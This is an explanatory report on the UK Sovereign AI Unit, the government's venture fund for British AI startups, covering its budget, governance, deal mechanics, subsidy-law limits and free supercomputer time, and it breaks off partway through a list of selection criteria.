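# How the UK Sovereign AI Unit is designed as a venture fund inside government

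## The unit, its money and the terms needed to understand it

The Sovereign AI Unit is a British government body that buys shares in young artificial intelligence (AI) companies. It launched on 16 April 2026 with about £500 million of public money. British governments have more often helped such companies through grants, or by putting money into private investment funds whose managers choose the companies. The unit chooses companies itself. It also offers them free time on public supercomputers, fast visas for foreign researchers, grants for shared datasets and a route into government contracts, none of which a private investor can provide.

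Ministers called the unit the first effort of its kind and, in the UK Government's launch press release, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, likened it to "a venture capital fund with the muscle of the state behind it". It is new mainly because it combines the two. The British state already bought shares in startups through the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which backs technologies with both civilian and military uses, and sometimes through the British Business Bank, the state-owned development bank. Leong (2025), a government whip in the House of Lords, wrote in a letter to another peer that the unit's purpose was to ensure Britain could "access, influence and, where necessary, control" critical AI. The letter also ruled out total self-reliance as an aim.

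The Sovereign AI Fund is the part of the unit that buys shares. Officials often use the names of the unit and the fund interchangeably. On the government's grants website, for instance, Sovereign AI describes the fund as the giver of grants. This is usually harmless, but it makes it hard to tell how much money is available for shares.

### Grants, shares and funding rounds

A grant is money given for a stated purpose. A company that spends it as agreed does not have to repay it, and the giver receives no shares. If the company later becomes worth billions, the state gains only indirectly, through taxes, jobs or the research the grant paid for.

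An equity investment is money given in exchange for shares. The company does not repay this money either, or pay interest on it. The investor normally gets money back by selling the shares later, at a gain or a loss, and loses the whole investment if the company fails. *State capital meets supercomputing*, by the law firm Bristows, makes the same distinction between the fund and ordinary government grant-making, because the fund aims to earn a return for the taxpayer.

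Young companies usually sell new shares in batches called funding rounds. The earliest are called pre-seed and seed, and later ones have letters (Series A, Series B and so on). Investors who buy in the same round are co-investing. Typically one of them, the lead investor, negotiates the price with the company and the others accept it.

That price implies a valuation, which is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Suppose the founders own all 8 million shares in a company, and an investor agrees that the company is worth £40 million before the investment. Each share then costs £5. The company sells the investor 2 million new shares for £10 million, which brings the total to 10 million shares and the valuation to £50 million. The investor now owns 20% of the company, and the founders own 80%.

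This drop is called dilution, meaning that a holder's percentage shrinks because the company has issued more shares to other people. Dilution doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer, and the founders' shares are still worth £40 million on paper. But it continues as the company issues more shares. If the next round adds another 2.5 million shares and the first investor buys none of them, that investor's stake falls from 20% to 16%. A public fund that buys early and then stops buying will see its stake shrink in the same way, whatever its original size.

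Valuations also need some caution because they are based on the price of a small share of the company. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (November 2026) announced that the fund had joined a $70 million round valuing the startup Agon at $450 million. If that figure includes the new money, the round's public and private investors together bought just under 16% of the company, and nobody had offered $450 million for all of it.

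### How a private venture fund works

Venture capital is equity investment in young companies, most of which return little while a few return a great deal. The managers of a private venture fund mostly invest money from pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich families, who commit it for about ten years and have no say in which companies the managers pick. The managers find the companies, negotiate the terms, often sit on the boards, and eventually sell the shares. They commonly take a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund and about 20% of any profit.

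Much of these managers' behaviour follows from the arithmetic of their funds. A £100 million fund might pay £20 million in fees over its life and invest the other £80 million in 20 companies, £4 million each. Suppose ten fail completely, seven return only what they cost (£28 million), two return five times their cost (£40 million) and one returns forty times its cost (£160 million). The fund ends with £228 million, and after the managers take a fifth of the £128 million profit, the outside investors have roughly doubled their money. Without the best company, the fund would end with £68 million, a heavy loss.

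Venture managers look for companies that could become enormous, and they tolerate many failures. Failures tend to come early, because a weak startup runs out of cash within a few years while a strong one may take ten to be sold or listed on a stock market. A fund can look poor for half its life and still turn out well, or look promising on paper and never pay out. Private managers are accountable, in principle, because they must go back to the same outside investors to raise their next fund.

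The unit copies the portfolio and terms of a private venture fund. Sovereign AI tells founders on its homepage that it matches what private venture firms offer. However, its money comes from one backer, the taxpayer, who did not choose to invest. It has a running-costs budget instead of a management fee. According to Sovereign AI's recruitment notice, *Managing Partner*, this budget is several million pounds and is at the post-holder's discretion.

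The fund's success is also judged differently from that of a private fund, whose outside investors mainly care about their returns. In *Sovereign AI Fund*, a written answer to Parliament on 22 May, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the fund would be judged on whether it grows important AI companies and anchors them in Britain, draws in private capital, and strengthens British AI more widely, alongside the usual controls on public money (Narayan, 2026). These aims can conflict, because the most profitable time to sell may be when a foreign buyer makes an offer.

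### From the action plan to the launch

TechRound, a startup news site, traces the proposal for the unit to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Keir Starmer's government launched in January 2025. In June 2025, the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. It gave the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) £2 billion to carry out the plan, including up to £500 million to create the unit, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

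Officials disagree about when the unit began. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 dates it to November 2025. But Narayan (2025), in *Sovereign AI Unit*, told Parliament in September 2025 that the department had set it up and that its main funding would start the following April. Leong's letter, dated 19 January 2025, puts the start "a year ago". The printed year is presumably a mistake for 2026, since the action plan was only days old in January 2025.

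A small team probably worked through 2025 and took on its present form in stages. Early on, it put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium building a dataset for drug discovery, and £5 million into Encode, a fellowship for researchers using AI in science. This spending was not venture capital. The unit's mandate was also wide. In its catalogue of national AI policies, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists investment in computing infrastructure and agreements with the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI among the unit's activities.

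The unit turned towards venture capital with the choice of its chair. On 21 November 2025 Narayan (2025), in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, told a House of Lords committee that the chair would be James Wise, a partner at the London venture firm Balderton. TechRound reported at the launch that Wise would remain a partner there while chairing the unit. In September 2025 Narayan had expected the unit to invest through the British Business Bank, but by May 2026 its investment vehicle was British Technology Investments (BTI), a company DSIT already owned.

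Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced the unit's launch on 16 April 2026 at the self-driving car company Wayve. The unit named one company in which it would buy shares and six others that would get supercomputer time. UKTN's *UK government to launch £500m sovereign AI fund* (2026) described the unit as a venture capital fund within government.

### Who is responsible now

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and in his first week broke up DSIT, the department that had launched the unit three months earlier. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, sets out the new arrangement. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, took responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The business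 department took on science and innovation, including help for start-ups and growing firms, and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST).

A fund that buys shares in AI startups could fall under either heading, and the fact sheet does not mention the unit. Ball (2026) judged in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the prime minister had scattered technology policy across government. Seven weeks later, ministers conceded that some parts of the old department had still not been reassigned, according to Koopman (2026) in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

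The announcements of November 2026 are the best evidence of which department the unit ended up in. The Cabinet Office announced the Agon investment in its own name and Narayan's. Twelve days earlier, it had published *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) jointly with DBIST and the British Business Bank. That announcement includes a comment from the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, placed after Narayan's. DBIST may be named only because the bank co-invested in that deal.

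The Cabinet Office now speaks for the unit, with Narayan as the responsible minister, and DBIST has an interest through its work on innovation and its links to the bank. The position of BTI is less clear. In May it was DSIT's company, and its board oversaw the fund's performance, but the July fact sheet does not say who took it over. This matters because the fund makes its equity investments through BTI.

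### The £500 million and what is left for shares

Ministers have described the unit's original budget as "up to", "almost" and "around" £500 million. It probably covers four years. Funding was due to start in April 2026, the Spending Review set capital budgets as far as 2029–30, and the unit's grants page refers to a four-year period. Spread evenly over four years, £500 million would be £125 million a year.

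Buying shares counts as capital spending, which is spending on assets that keep their value beyond the year. In a memorandum explaining its budget to Parliament, DSIT (2026) reported a £150.3 million rise in the capital budget of its digital economy team. It attributed the rise mainly to the expansion of the public supercomputer network and Sovereign AI, "including equity investments", but did not say how much was due to each.

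The larger uncertainty is whether the £500 million includes the "£282 million offer" of research and development (R&D) support for AI startups, which the government announced at the launch without making clear whether the money was additional. If it is included, at most £218 million of the original money is left for shares.

The £500 million appears to include the R&D money. The Spending Review gave that sum to the whole unit, not just to the part that invests. In a second written answer, headed *Sovereign AI Fund*, on 8 June, Narayan (2026) described an effort "backed by around £500 million" that combines equity investment, public computing, R&D funding and help with government contracts.

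But the same sentence also includes supercomputer time, and the Spending Review funded the expansion of the supercomputer network separately. Narayan may have been listing what the unit offers, without meaning that the £500 million pays for all of it. The department's table of R&D plans (DSIT, 2025) doesn't settle the question either. It has no line for Sovereign AI, but it leaves out about £3 billion of the total, which could include the £282 million.

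Two schemes look like the bulk of the R&D offer. One is the grants programme for shared datasets and automated laboratories, which the government announced at the launch as part of that offer. It began with a £9 million round and may grow to £160 million over four years, subject to approvals. In August 2026 the UK Government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* opened a scheme under which departments pay startups to develop and test products for them. Together the two come to £260 million, close to the £282 million, though the government did not say in August whether the second scheme belongs to the offer. (Narayan's letter of November 2025 also promised up to £100 million to buy British AI chips for public supercomputers. That is a different commitment.)

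On balance the £282 million more likely lies inside the £500 million than outside it, but the published figures do not settle the matter.

### The extra money in the October 2026 Budget

The Budget of 28 October 2026 added to the total, but two departments have given different figures for the increase. Four days earlier, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed a further £60 million to help the fund invest directly in British AI companies. This included investment in a new field, physical and industrial AI, which covers robots and AI built into factories and energy systems. Koopman (2026) reported the same figure on Budget day in *Budget 2026*. On 23 November, the Cabinet Office wrote that the chancellor had announced an additional £140 million at the Budget, and mentioned the same new field.

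The fund's homepage gives its size as more than £600 million, which fits an addition of £140 million to the £500 million (£640 million in total) better than an addition of £60 million (£560 million). The homepage text probably dates from after the Budget, since it lists physical and industrial AI among the fund's priorities.

The £80 million gap remains unexplained. Perhaps the £60 million was for buying shares and the other £80 million was for the rest of the unit's work. That would fit the Treasury's phrase about investing directly, but it is a guess. The sum is less likely to have grown between the Treasury's preview and the Budget, because Koopman's report on Budget day still had the lower figure.

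With both figures open, the money available for shares could be any of the following.

| Most that could go into shares (£ million) | Before the Budget | With £60 million added | With £140 million added |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D offer inside the £500 million | 218 | 278 | 358 |
| R&D offer separate | 500 | 560 | 640 |

All six figures are upper limits, because they assume that the full £500 million arrives, all the Budget money goes into shares, and nothing else is deducted. A founder used to private funds would take "fund size" to mean roughly the amount available to invest. If the R&D offer does come out of the £500 million, that amount is at most 56% of the £640 million. The fund invests at most £10 million at a time. At that size, the lowest figure after the Budget would pay for 27 investments and the highest for 64, if the fund kept nothing back to reinvest in the same companies in later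 rounds.

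## How the state buys shares in a startup

The fund follows much the same steps as a private venture firm when it invests. Its staff meet the founders and check the company, a committee decides, and lawyers draw up the contract. The main differences are who can approve the purchase, which body owns the shares afterwards, and what the law requires of the price.

### Which companies qualify

The fund backs British companies, but it interprets "British" loosely. In August 2026 the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* described every startup the unit supports as anchored in the country by its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of its staff. Read literally, any one of these is enough, so a company with founders in London and most of its engineers in California would qualify. However, this described companies already chosen, and the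 fund may require more of applicants.

The fund probably prefers to invest in companies registered in Britain. The law firm Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* notes that the government will pay the legal fees of overseas startups that want to "flip" into a UK limited company. In a flip, shareholders swap their shares in the foreign company for shares in a new British one, which becomes the parent. Some British founders would also need to flip, because they registered their companies in Delaware to suit American investors. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* reported the same offer at the launch. Travers Smith adds that the fund doesn't require companies to stay in Britain afterwards.

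The company should also work in one of the fund's priority sectors. Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, the unit's home page, listed five in October 2026:

- computing infrastructure, such as new kinds of chip and the software that shares work between them
- foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), especially designs that need less computing power
- health and life sciences, including drug discovery
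- tools for scientific research, such as the design of materials and proteins
- trust, safety and assurance, meaning the testing and monitoring of AI systems.

Physical and industrial AI became the sixth with that month's Budget. The list is broad but leaves out many ordinary AI businesses, such as apps that use another company's model to write marketing copy. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) says the unit will concentrate on fields where Britain already has strengths and where government backing could be decisive, and promises regular updates to the list.

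A company needs commercial promise as well as strategic value. James Wise, the unit's chair, said at the launch that companies "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success", according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). Venture funds look for such companies because a few large successes have to cover the losses on other investments. A company can therefore be useful to the country and still be wrong for the fund. For example, a firm that tests AI systems for hospitals might do important work and earn a steady profit but never grow fifty-fold. A grant or a government contract would suit it better.

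The fund is less strict about a company's age. Its home page gives the range as "pre-seed to growth", while the May strategy describes early-stage investment as the usual case. In November 2026 the fund joined a later-stage round, a Series C in the chip designer Fractile, at a valuation of more than £5 billion.

### From first meeting to approval

Founders can approach the unit through its website, and its staff also look for companies. Some startups come to the fund after receiving supercomputer time from the unit.

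If the staff are interested, they carry out due diligence, the checks an investor makes before signing. For a young AI company, they usually check whether the technology works as the founders say, whether the company owns its code and patents (a university or former employer may have a claim), who holds the existing shares, and how long the cash will last. When several investors take part in a round, the lead investor often does most of this work, and the others check what matters most to them.

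A public investor has more to check than a private one. The top official of a department is personally accountable to Parliament for its spending, and DSIT's statement on this accountability (2026) lists three standards: regularity, propriety and value for money. Roughly, the spending must be within the law and Parliament's authority, meet the standards of conduct expected of public bodies, and be worth what it costs. An official needs a written case at the time of the investment, while a private partner can back a founder on instinct and explain it to investors years later.

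In most venture firms, the person who finds a company writes a memo recommending it to an investment committee. The fund has staff in equivalent jobs. Joséphine Kant, then its head of ventures, met the founder of the chip company OLIX before the fund invested, and has said she left the first meeting convinced of his importance. She and her colleagues presumably recommend deals to the fund's committee, but ministers have described only what happens after a proposal reaches it.

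Narayan told Parliament in May 2026 that an independent Investment Committee would take "the vast majority" of individual decisions, and that the board of BTI might decide exceptional cases. The fund's managing partner chairs the committee. Narayan described this post as a civil service appointment, so "independent" must mean independent of ministers, not of government. The managing partner also heads the investment team whose proposals the committee judges, as is often the case in private firms, but must step aside where a personal or financial interest could conflict with a decision.

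Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and risk appetite (how much chance of loss they will accept) and answer to Parliament for the result, but they do not take part in individual deals. A Strategy Board oversees the whole programme. The MP who asked about approvals also asked what part the fund's chair would play in them, but Narayan's answer did not mention the chair.

| Who | What they do |
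|---|---|
| Ministers | Set the mission, budget and risk appetite, and answer to Parliament |
| Sovereign AI Strategy Board | Oversees the whole programme |
| BTI board | Delegates authority to the committee, reviews performance and may decide exceptional cases |
| Investment Committee | Takes most investment decisions, up to a set limit |
| Investment staff | Find and check companies, and presumably recommend them |

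### Delegated authority and speed

The committee can decide by itself because it has delegated authority, which is standing permission to commit public money up to a limit. All government spending depends on such permissions. DSIT explains that the Treasury gives each department a limit, within which the department's top official can spend money voted by Parliament without specific Treasury approval. That official sets smaller limits for senior colleagues and for public bodies outside the department. A proposal above a public body's limit goes to the department, and one above the department's limit goes to the Treasury. BTI's board, in turn, delegates authority to the Investment Committee.

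Narayan did not give the committee's limit, but if it were £10 million, the committee could approve an £8 million purchase at a single meeting, while a £15 million purchase would have to go to BTI's board, and perhaps further.

The fund rarely controls the timetable of a funding round. Once a lead investor and a company agree a price, they usually want to finish the round within weeks, and a popular startup has more willing investors than shares to sell. If an official had to write a business case for each purchase and get it approved by the department and the Treasury, the round would often close first. Slow approval would therefore make the portfolio smaller and also worse, because the companies able to wait tend to be those that other investors had turned down.

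The fund announced its second equity investment eleven days after the launch and its fifth by the end of July, so its approval process can keep up with private funding rounds. It is unclear how long a typical decision takes, because staff had begun work on the first deals before the launch. Still, the early record is better than some venture capitalists feared. Travers Smith called government and speed "not natural bedfellows", and Tech.eu reported criticism from investors that the fund might be bureaucratic and slow.

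To move quickly, the fund has fewer people examine each deal beforehand. Most of the control comes earlier, when ministers set the budget and the limits, or later, when the committee reports monthly to BTI's board and the Strategy Board. DSIT's ordinary project rules followed a similar logic, placing a project in the top tier of scrutiny if it would cost £100 million or more over its life, or £500 million or more if an outside public body ran it. The fund as a whole is around that size, but no single share purchase comes close.

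The break-up of DSIT in July 2026 disrupted this chain, because BTI's permission to spend came from DSIT's top official. That official had published the statement of how the chain worked eight days before the break-up, and wrote that it would apply until revised. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* reported that the business department and the Cabinet Office would split the governance of the fund. The fund has kept investing since, so someone evidently still has the authority to approve deals.

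### The company that makes the investments

A government department can own shares directly, but ministers chose to make the fund's equity investments through British Technology Investments (BTI). BTI therefore presumably signs the investment contract and appears as the shareholder in a startup's records.

The Companies House register entry, *British Technology Investments Limited*, dates BTI to September 2019 and lists its business as venture and development capital. BTI is a company limited by guarantee, so instead of shareholders it has members, who promise to pay a fixed sum (often £1) if it closes with debts. Before the Sovereign AI fund existed, BTI invested in advanced technology firms through the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, according to the UK government's *British Technology Investments Ltd*. Both funds joined the November 2026 round of the defence startup Agon,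 so if both still use BTI, it invested twice in that round.

British Technology Investments (BTI), whose board now reviews the fund's performance, was a small organisation for the job. Endole's *British Technology Investments Limited*, a business-data firm's summary of the company's filings, puts its net assets at £41.75 million in March 2024. Even the lowest estimate of what the fund can spend on shares after the Budget, £278 million, is more than six times that. In July 2026, three months after the launch, DSIT was still giving BTI as its example of a small public body that receives "minimal funding", though the description was probably left over from earlier years.

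The government originally planned to invest through the British Business Bank, not BTI. In answers to Parliament, Narayan gave no reason for the change. One likely reason is control. The bank has its own board and belonged to the business department's side of government, while BTI already belonged to DSIT and could let the unit's own committee choose investments. BTI was also already a venture investor, which saved the time needed to set up a new company. The change moved the choice of companies from an established investor to a new team.

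### How much the fund invests at a time

The top of Sovereign AI's stated range for a single investment fell from £20 million to £10 million within weeks of the fund's launch. In April 2026 the unit's mission page, *Building Britain's AI Future*, gave the range as "between £1m and £20m". On 27 April a note to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* put typical equity investments at around £1–10 million, with the caveat that every company's circumstances would be different. Two days later Boardwave (2026), a network for software company leaders, was still telling its members that the cap was £20 million. The unit's strategy in May set a maximum of £10 million, and by October its home page gave £1–10 million, although the page's description for search engines still had the old range.

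None of these pages gives a reason for the change. £10 million may be the usual maximum and £20 million the most the fund would ever invest, although the strategy and the home page now give £10 million as the limit, without the word "typical". The higher figure may have covered more than shares, because the home page separately offers "awards and contracts of up to £10M", which would bring the total to £20 million. Or officials may have decided to spread the money over more companies. These are guesses, and £10 million is the safer figure for a founder to plan on.

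The government treats the size of individual investments as commercially sensitive and does not publish it, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a deal exceeded £10 million. Some of this information should become public later, because a company registered in Britain must report each new issue of shares to Companies House, including the price, and name its shareholders in later filings. Unless another company holds the shares on BTI's behalf, readers could use these filings to work out BTI's stake and roughly what it cost.

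An investment of £10 million buys a fifth of a company valued at £50 million, which is enough for a real say in how it runs. The same amount would buy less than 0.2% of Fractile at a valuation of more than £5 billion. A limit on the size of each investment therefore gives the fund much more influence over a young company than over one that already has a high valuation.

### Market terms and subsidy law

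The unit tells founders that it invests on "market terms", meaning the terms a private investor would get. These include the share price and the rights attached to the shares. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the founders' ordinary shares lack. The most important is a liquidation preference. If the company closes or sells for a low price, preferred shareholders get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Investors also commonly get the right to buy enough shares in the next round to keep their percentage, to see regular accounts, and to veto a few major decisions.

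Market terms are good for founders, who don't have to learn a special government contract, and for other investors, who don't have to worry that the state has bought special powers. They also have a legal purpose. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 replaced the European Union's state aid rules in Britain after Brexit, and limits the help that public bodies can give to particular businesses. Under the Act, a subsidy has four features:

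- it is financial assistance from public resources
- it gives a business an economic advantage
- it favours some businesses over others
- it could affect competition or investment within the UK, or trade or investment with other countries.

When BTI buys shares in a startup, it uses public money to help one chosen business, usually in a competitive international industry. Whether the purchase counts as a subsidy therefore normally depends on whether the startup gets an economic advantage. Under the Act, it gets one only if the terms are more favourable than it could reasonably have expected to find on the market. Lawyers call this the commercial market operator principle. In practice, officials ask whether a private investor who cared only about risk and return would have accepted the same deal.

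The easiest way to pass is to invest alongside such an investor. Suppose a private venture firm leads a round at £10 a share, and BTI buys the same class of shares at the same price on the same day. The private firm has risked its own money on the same terms, which is strong evidence that they are commercial. But if private investors would pay no more than £8 and BTI pays £10 for each of a million shares, the company receives an advantage of £2 million over what the market would have given it.

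A matching price is weaker evidence in some rounds than in others. If the state supplies £9 million and a private investor £1 million, the smaller investment does not show that any private investor would have put in £9 million. An existing shareholder may invest more mainly to rescue an earlier investment. And if a private firm joins only because BTI has already promised to, its participation is little evidence of what the market would have done without the state. The fund's practice of investing alongside private firms therefore serves a legal purpose as well as a financial one, provided those firms invest substantial sums and decide independently.

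A public body may give a subsidy, but must first assess the subsidy against principles in the Act, including whether it serves a specific policy purpose, is proportionate, and changes what the business would otherwise have done. The body must also publish details of most larger subsidies in a public database. A competitor whose interests are affected can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review the decision, and the tribunal can order the company to pay the money back. For a startup in the middle of a funding round, these rules would mean delay and the risk of a large bill later. The fund avoids most of this by investing on market terms.

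The fund can choose a company for strategic reasons, but it can't use those reasons to justify paying above the market price. It therefore has to win over founders with something other than a better valuation, which is partly why the unit stresses its other offers. Buying shares on commercial terms doesn't settle the legal position of those offers. Free supercomputer time, for example, is plainly better than market terms, so the unit has to justify it separately if it counts as a subsidy.

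The rule is also awkward for the fund's supporters, because the stronger the evidence that a private investor would have accepted the deal, the less clear it is that the company needed public money.

### The fund and the British Business Bank

The British Business Bank mostly invests through private venture funds. Tech.eu's *British Business Bank invests £180M across AI and deeptech funds* (2026) reported in October that the bank was putting £180 million into six funds, an average of £30 million each. (Deeptech means companies built on new science or engineering.) Travers Smith notes that picking companies directly, as the Sovereign AI Fund does, carries a different kind of risk.

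The bank also has a team that buys shares directly, so its work overlaps with the fund's. Wise's remarks at the launch suggest that the two would divide investments by size. The fund would invest early, and its companies would have a "hotline" to the bank, he said, when they needed larger rounds. This makes sense because the fund invests at most £10 million at a time, and a company that does well will soon need far more. Travers Smith argues that British startups have had enough seed money but run short at the growth stage, a gap that the fund's cheques are too small to fill.

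The fund and the bank have also invested in the same funding rounds. Both joined the April 2026 round of Ineffable Intelligence, which is building AI that learns from its own experience, and Fractile's round in November. The UK government specified that the fund's money for Ineffable was in addition to the bank's. Total public investment in a company can therefore be well above the fund's £10 million limit, and the state's total stake is the sum of the two holdings. The bank and BTI have separate boards, and each decides for itself when to sell.

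Joint investment with the bank does not by itself help with subsidy law, because the bank is also a public body and the price it agrees to pay is poor evidence of what a private investor would pay. In Fractile's case, three private firms, CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint, invested in the same round, which is better evidence.

The July reorganisation may strengthen or weaken the bank's ties to the fund. The Cabinet Office announced that the new business department would have stronger links to the bank, while responsibility for AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office.

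### What happens to the money

In an invented example, a startup has 9 million shares, and investors agree that they are worth £10 each. The company's pre-money valuation, meaning its value before the new money arrives, is therefore £90 million. BTI buys 1 million new shares for £10 million. The company is now worth £100 million, and BTI owns 10% of it.

For simplicity, BTI is the only buyer in this example. If a private lead investor had also put in £20 million at the same price, the company would have been worth £120 million after the round, and BTI's £10 million would have bought 8.3% of the company.

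The company does well and raises money twice more. Each time it issues enough new shares to reduce every existing shareholder's percentage by a fifth, and BTI buys none of them. Then a larger company buys the whole business for £1 billion.

| Event | Total shares | Price per share | Value of company | BTI's stake | Value of BTI's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI invests £10 million | 10 million | £10 | £100 million | 10% | £10 million |
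| Others invest £50 million | 12.5 million | £20 | £250 million | 8% | £20 million |
| Others invest £120 million | 15.625 million | £38.40 | £600 million | 6.4% | £38.4 million |
| Sale | 15.625 million | £64 | £1 billion | 6.4% | £64 million |

BTI gets back £64 million, or 6.4 times its money. If this takes eight years, the return is about 26% a year. Dilution has reduced BTI's percentage stake by more than a third, but the company could not have grown without the later rounds, and the smaller stake is worth more because the company is much larger.

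BTI could have kept its 10% by buying a tenth of each later round, for £5 million and then £12 million. It would have received £100 million at the sale on a total investment of £27 million. The extra £17 million would have earned only about twice its cost, because BTI would have paid a higher price for those shares. The £12 million purchase would also have exceeded the fund's current limit.

Now suppose the company fails two years after BTI's investment, before either of the later rounds. It has spent the £10 million. It sells its patents and equipment for £3 million and owes £2 million to lenders, staff and suppliers, who are paid before shareholders, so £1 million is left. If BTI has a normal liquidation preference and nobody else does, it receives the whole £1 million and loses £9 million. With ordinary shares it would receive a tenth of that £1 million, or £100,000. If the debts had been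 £3 million or more, it would have received nothing in either case. BTI does not have to pay the company's remaining debts, so it can't lose more than the £10 million it put in.

An outcome in between is common in venture capital. The company raises both later rounds, falls short of expectations, and sells for £150 million with no debts. If all shares were equal, BTI's 6.4% would be worth £9.6 million, and it would nearly break even. But investors have put in £180 million altogether, so if they all have preferences, the sale doesn't raise enough to repay them. If the preferences rank equally, BTI gets £8.3 million. Later investors sometimes negotiate the right to be paid first, in which case they take the full £150 million and BTI gets nothing, even though the company sold for more than it was worth when BTI invested.

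The £54 million profit from the successful sale would cover the complete loss of five other £10 million investments, with £4 million left over. If six failed completely for every such success, the fund would lose money.

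## Free supercomputer time and the option to invest later

The unit gives startups free time on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's public network of AI supercomputers, without requiring them to sell it shares. In return, some of the first six recipients gave the fund first claim on a future investment.

### The machines and who uses them

Developers train AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A large model can occupy hundreds or thousands of them for weeks. The AIRR opened in July 2025 with two supercomputers. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, and Dawn, at Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that neither number had changed since the opening (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

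In May, Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) put the network's capacity at more than 5,500 GPUs. Isambard-AI and Dawn together have 6,472, and the lower figure is close to Isambard-AI's total alone. The unit may have left out Dawn because software written for Nvidia chips often needs changes to run on Dawn's Intel chips. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* says that the startups' time is on Isambard-AI and that the machine's technical team was already helping the first companies set up.

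The startups share the network with many other users. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice seeking a site for the next machine, describes the AIRR as free to researchers, public bodies and small and medium-sized companies. One such company, Astronomical AI, used Isambard-AI to train models on CT scans for diagnosing lung cancer. Hazell (2026), who works for the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, writes in *UK Sovereign AI* that the AI Security Institute has also used the machine to study how attackers can corrupt a model's training data.

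### How much computing a million GPU hours buys

The unit offers each startup up to one million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one GPU, so the full allowance could run about 114 GPUs day and night for a year. A startup could also use it up in three months on about 460 GPUs, a twelfth of Isambard-AI, if the operators could free that many at once.

Running nonstop, 5,500 GPUs would supply about 48 million GPU hours a year. The real supply is lower because maintenance and gaps between jobs leave some GPUs idle. If each of the first six recipients got the full million hours, together they would use about an eighth of the 48 million. The government announced the six without giving any company's allocation.

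Small companies can also apply to the AIRR through its ordinary routes. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists these routes and their limits. The largest amounts of computing time for researchers came through separate calls, described in the government's *AIRR compute opportunity* and *AI open access call*.

| Route | Main users | Most GPU hours per project |
|---|---|---|
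| Gateway | First-time users of AI supercomputers | 10,000 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research teams, including companies | 150,000 |
| AI for Science call | Scientists in priority fields | 1 million |
| AI open access call (closed July 2026) | Researchers and AI developers | 1.4 million |
| Sovereign AI | Startups chosen by the unit | 1 million |

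For a small company developing a product, the unit's maximum is therefore 50 times what Rapid Access allows. It is not unusually large compared with what the government offers scientists, who could request more than any startup could in the summer of 2026.

### What the time is worth

Startups can rent similar chips from cloud companies, so rental prices give a rough value for the free hours. The chip in Isambard-AI, the GH200, combines one Nvidia GPU with an ordinary processor. GPUTable's comparison site, *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, listed it from $2.29 an hour in September 2026.

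Price data is better for the H100, a widely rented Nvidia GPU of the same generation. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an hourly price of $2.74 from an index of actual rentals and a median of $3.53 among advertised rates. The table converts these prices at $1.33 to the pound, the rate Global Government Forum used earlier in the year.

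| Price used | Dollars per GPU hour | Value of one million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest GH200 listing | 2.29 | £1.7 million |
| H100, actual rentals | 2.74 | £2.1 million |
| H100, median advertised rate | 3.53 | £2.7 million |

The middle row is probably the best guide, because customers paid that price. At that price, a full allocation is worth about £2 million, which is twice the fund's smallest equity investment and a fifth of its largest.

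Founders may value the hours more highly than this suggests, because they give up no shares for them. If a startup worth £20 million had to raise £2 million from investors to rent the same hours, those investors would then own 9% of the company.

But a company that would have rented only 300,000 hours saves only what those hours would have cost, and it can't use the remaining free hours to pay salaries. The state's cost is different too, because it has already bought the machines. An extra hour uses some electricity and staff time, and displaces whatever another user would have done with the chip.

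Rental prices also rose during the year. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported that the cloud company Nebius was raising its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17–21% from 1 October. A customer paying those rates would have paid about £2.4 million in October for GPU hours that cost £2 million in September.

### How the unit chooses recipients

The unit's first offer of computer time, in the summer of 2025, was for researchers. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* asked them to show that a shortage of computing, not of expertise, was holding them back. The offer to startups came in March 2026. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* put the value of their access at around £20 million a year. This must be the total for all the companies, since one full allocation is worth about £2 million.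 At October's rental price, £20 million would pay for just under 10 million GPU hours.

Startups applied through an open call. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria for judging them:

- strategic relevance to UK capability, meaning that the work would strengthen something Britain needs or is already good at
- a scaling pathway, or a believable route from research to a large business
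- technical quality and research ambition
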